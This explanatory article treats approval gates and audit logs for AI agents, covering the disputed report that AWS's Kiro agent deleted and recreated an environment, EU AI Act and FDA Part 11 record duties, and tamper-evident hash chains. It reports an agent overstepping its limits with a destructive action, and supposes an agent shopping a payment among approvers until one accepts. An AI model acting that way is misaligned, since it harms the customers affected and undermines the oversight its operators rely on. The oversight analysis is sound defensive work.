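An outage at AWS shows how much can depend on who has to approve an agent's changes. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company's coding tool Kiro had played a part in an interruption in mid-December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to delete an environment and rebuild it.

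Amazon answered in a public post that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. The two accounts differ on several points:

| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" | A role with the wrong permissions; the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
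| Extent | A system that customers use | Only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one region in mainland China |
| Second incident | Involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer | Took place outside AWS |

The Financial Times reported that Amazon had acknowledged the second incident but said it hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its post, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Reports also differ on when it happened. The Reuters story in The Standard places both incidents in December, while The Decoder places the second only "in recent months".

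Amazon and the Financial Times disagree less about permissions than their dispute suggests. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers in both incidents hadn't needed a second person's approval, which the company would normally require. The overly broad role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and because no second approval was needed, no colleague had a chance to stop it.

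Amazon says that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default and that users configure which actions it may take. Neither Amazon's statements nor the press accounts establish whether it did so before this deletion. The engineer may have turned the prompts off, given a standing approval, or read the request and agreed to it. In the last case there was a gate, but the approver was the same person who had given Kiro the job. AWS advises customers to require stricter approval for certain actions, including deletions.

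Amazon confirms that AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access (access to the systems that customers use) after the outage. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error, but a company might well add a second reviewer after an ordinary human mistake, so the change doesn't show what caused the outage. It is also unclear what the colleague reviews. If a colleague reviews each change, the rule works like the finance manager's approval of each large payment. If a colleague only agrees that an engineer may have access, the rule is closer to a standing approval, and the agent could still delete something that nobody else had looked at.

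A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned several failures of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press accounts of an internal document that first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and then dropped the reference. The accounts also quoted a senior manager's plan for "controlled friction" in changes to critical parts of the site. Amazon replied that AWS wasn't involved, that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and that only one incident involved an AI tool. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a gate on the tool's actions would not have helped, because it was the engineer who acted.

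## What the law requires an approval record to contain

Amazon and the Financial Times can disagree about Kiro partly because nobody has published a record showing whether the tool asked for permission and who agreed. If a company's agent paid a fraudster, auditors or a court would ask the company the same questions. Two laws can help in judging what the record should contain, although neither is likely to cover the $7,200 invoice. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to what companies use them for. Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) governs electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires, for example from makers of drugs and medical devices.

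### A hiring agent and an invoice agent

The AI Act's logging and oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

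Suppose a company runs two agents. One ranks job applicants and proposes rejection emails, which a recruiter has to approve. The other matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and proposes payments. The hiring agent is probably high-risk because it influences who gets a job. The invoice agent probably isn't, however large the payments, because paying suppliers isn't a comparable use. That could change if the company also used it to decide which individual customers deserve credit.

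The boundary isn't fully settled. The 2024 Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. An agent that files applications by job number might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants probably wouldn't be. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification.

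In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays to technical standards and in appointing national authorities.

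A hiring agent put on the market before December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Agent products change monthly, and companies and regulators may well disagree about whether a new language model counts as a significant change.

### Logs, reviewers and over-reliance in the AI Act

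The European Commission's *Article 12* (April 2026) requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same opening rule with the new start dates.

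Article 12 doesn't list required log fields for most systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing people in a crowd by their faces, where the logs must identify the people who verified a match. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require the hiring agent's logs to name the recruiter.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercise oversight. This is an interpretation of Article 12, but it fits approvals well. If a log shows only that the agent sent 40 rejection emails, nobody can tell from it whether a recruiter read the applications. The Omnibus provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles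 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and these may settle how much detail the logs need.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the Omnibus changes, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require an approval gate, but for remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

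Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the law. Awareness is a modest requirement, since a recruiter can take a course on automation bias and still approve 400 rejections in an hour. The provider designs the approval screen, but the deployer decides how many requests each recruiter receives, so neither controls all the causes of the bias.

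The European Commission's *Article 26* (May 2026) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter with 400 requests and one hour to answer them arguably lacks support, but Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum workload, approval rate or minimum reading time. The deployer must also tell applicants that it is using the system in decisions about them.

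Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19 of the 2024 Act sets the same minimum for providers. GitLab keeps agent sessions for 30 days, and Power Automate keeps run history for 28 days by default. Either period would be too short if those records were a hiring agent's only logs.

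### When Part 11 applies

Part 11 depends on other FDA rules, which the agency calls predicate rules. It covers records that a predicate rule requires, if the company keeps them electronically instead of on paper or relies on the electronic version for regulated work. It also covers electronic submissions to the agency and electronic signatures that replace required handwritten ones. The FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003) interprets this scope narrowly, so a record that no predicate rule requires doesn't fall under Part 11 just because it is electronic.

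Part 11 would therefore probably not cover a printing firm's $7,200 invoice to a drug maker. If the firm had printed medicine labels, Part 11 would probably cover the drug maker's electronic record of inspecting them. It would probably also cover an electronic signature approving the release of a batch, if an agent proposed the release and FDA rules required the signature.

For covered records, the eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails". These record the date and time of operators' entries and of actions that create, change or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, so if the deputy corrects a wrong digit in her reason, the first version must stay readable. The company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to.

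In 2003, the FDA said it didn't intend to enforce Part 11's own requirements for audit trails and retention while it re-examined the rules. It still enforces the predicate rules, some of which also require dates or forbid obscuring earlier entries. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a guide to manufacturing records, described the re-examination as still pending. The 2003 guidance was still on the FDA website in May 2026.

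The eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), each signature must also belong to one person and be linked to its record so that nobody can easily copy it to another record. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password.

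Several approval methods from earlier sections would fail this test. The links in AWS's tutorial work without a login, and Cloudflare's sample button signs every approval as "admin". A decision by Microsoft's AI stage doesn't qualify either, because Part 11 defines a signature as something an individual adopts as the equivalent of a handwritten one. For the same reason, an old answer that UiPath's escalation memory reuses probably wouldn't count as a signature on the new record.

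A person who signs several records in one session must enter both components the first time and at least one each time after that. With 20 requests in the queue, the deputy might type her password 20 times. This makes it harder to click through the requests by reflex, though she could still sign without comparing the account numbers.

### A record of the rejected payment

The sample record below contains everything an auditor would need to follow the $7,200 payment from proposal to outcome. The two right-hand columns show how each law would treat the same fields if it applied, for example to a hiring decision under the AI Act or a batch release under Part 11. "Required" means the law names the field. "Open" means a general duty or another rule may require it. "Good practice" means neither the AI Act articles nor the Part 11 provisions discussed above require it.

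| Field | Entry for the invoice | EU AI Act | Part 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed arguments | Request PR-2291, 9 November 2026, 10:02 UTC: pay Hartley Print $7,200 for invoice HP-318, to the account ending 4471; the account on file ends 9036 | Open | Open |
| Rule and version | "Payments over $5,000 need a finance manager", version 3; payment held | Open | Good practice |
| People notified | Finance manager, 9 November, 10:03; deputy, 10 November, 10:03 | Good practice | Good practice |
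| Unanswered request | Manager's request expired 10 November, 10:03; no decision | Open | Open |
| Decision and time | Rejected 10 November, 11:20 | Open | Required |
| Deputy's identity | Dana Reyes, deputy finance manager, from her login | Open | Required |
| Meaning of the signature | Rejection of the payment, in place of the finance manager | Good practice | Required |
| Reason | "Account number differs from the one on file" | Open | Open |
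| Proof that nothing was paid | Payment function never called for PR-2291; bank records to 17 November show no payment for HP-318 | Good practice | Good practice |
| Corrections | None; the system would keep earlier versions | Open | Required |
| Retention | Seven years, under company policy | Required: usually at least six months | Required: as long as the record itself |

The Part 11 column applies when FDA rules require a signature on the decision. If they didn't, Part 11 wouldn't require the printed name or the meaning. The times are in UTC because the manager and the deputy may work in different time zones. The FDA doesn't expect the signer's local time, but it advises companies to make clear which time zone the record uses.

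The specimen includes the rule's version, which AWS's recommended log fields omit. If the company raises its limit to $10,000 in December, an auditor who reads the record the following year might need the version to understand why the software held a $7,200 payment.

To show that nothing was paid, the record needs an explicit final status, such as "closed, not executed", because a payment entry may be missing only because the software failed to write it. Somebody also has to compare the record with the bank's records, and should search by invoice number as well as request number. A search for PR-2291 alone would miss two $3,600 payments made for the same invoice under other request numbers.

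### How rejected and expired requests disappear

Developers often put the logging code in the payment function or directly after it. This records payments that go out, but the function never runs when the deputy rejects one, so the rejection isn't logged. An expired request is even easier to miss, because nobody clicks anything and there is no event to record unless a timer writes an entry when the deadline passes.

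Suppose an agent's gate holds 200 payments in a month. Approvers approve 181 and reject 12, five requests expire, and two are still open at month's end. The bank's system fails on two of the approved payments. A log of executed actions contains 179 entries, all approved. An auditor reading only that log would conclude that approvers never reject a payment and always answer, and would not find the invoice with the changed account.

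The remedy is to create the record as soon as the software holds the payment, before it notifies anyone, and to add each later event to it. The company can then check that the figures add up:

held = approved + rejected + expired + withdrawn + still open

In the example, 181 + 12 + 5 + 0 + 2 = 200. If the total is lower than the number of requests held, some requests have no recorded outcome. The number held should come from a separate source, such as the gate's own counter, because a request missing from both figures would go unnoticed.

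Neither law explicitly addresses this for approval gates. Under the AI Act, there is a good argument for logging the proposals that reviewers reject, because they can reveal risks. If recruiters overrule 40 of a hiring agent's 300 proposed rejections, those 40 cases are probably the best evidence that the agent ranks some applicants badly, and a log of sent rejection emails would omit them. Part 11 covers the deputy's entry if the record falls within its scope. Timeouts are less clear, because Part 11's audit trail rule refers to "operator entries and actions" and no operator acted.

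The closest parallel is the FDA's 2018 guidance on drug manufacturing. A company may invalidate a test result on good scientific grounds, but the original result must stay in the batch record with the investigation that justified excluding it. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep repeating a test and file only the result that passed. An agent could similarly propose the same payment to one approver after another until the third accepted it, and a log without the two rejections would make this look like an ordinary approval.

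### Logs that an administrator can edit

Even a complete log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can rewrite it, as they might with Salesforce's editable approval records. An honest administrator also can't prove that she left the entries unchanged if edits leave no trace.

Buta, in *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, an opinion post on a pharmaceutical engineering society's blog, describes a common version of this weakness. The application only adds rows to its log, so the log appears permanent, but anyone with sufficient database access can change or delete a row directly without the application detecting it. Buta argues that such a log doesn't meet Part 11's requirement for a "secure" audit trail. This reading is stricter than the rule's wording, and he acknowledges that the rule doesn't explicitly require his proposed solution, a hash chain.

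In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose entry 3 records the deputy's rejection and somebody changes it to "approved". The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person calculates a new hash for entry 3, the new hash won't match the one used in entry 4. A program that recalculates the chain every night can report the first entry that doesn't match.

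Buta's claim that a company can then "mathematically prove" that nobody has changed the log is too strong if the chain sits entirely in one database. Someone who can edit every entry can recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The company therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. Buta suggests signing that hash daily with a key stored offline or registering it with an outside time-stamping service, but he doesn't consider this necessary yet for most regulated systems.

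If two servers write at the same moment, both can read entry 7 and each add an entry 8, which splits the chain. The database must therefore allow only one write at a time. The chain does not protect entries made before it started. Adding hashes to them later proves little, because whoever adds the hashes could change the entries first.

A hash chain can't detect a rejection that nobody logged or a false name that the application recorded from the start, so it doesn't replace the monthly count or the reviewer's login.
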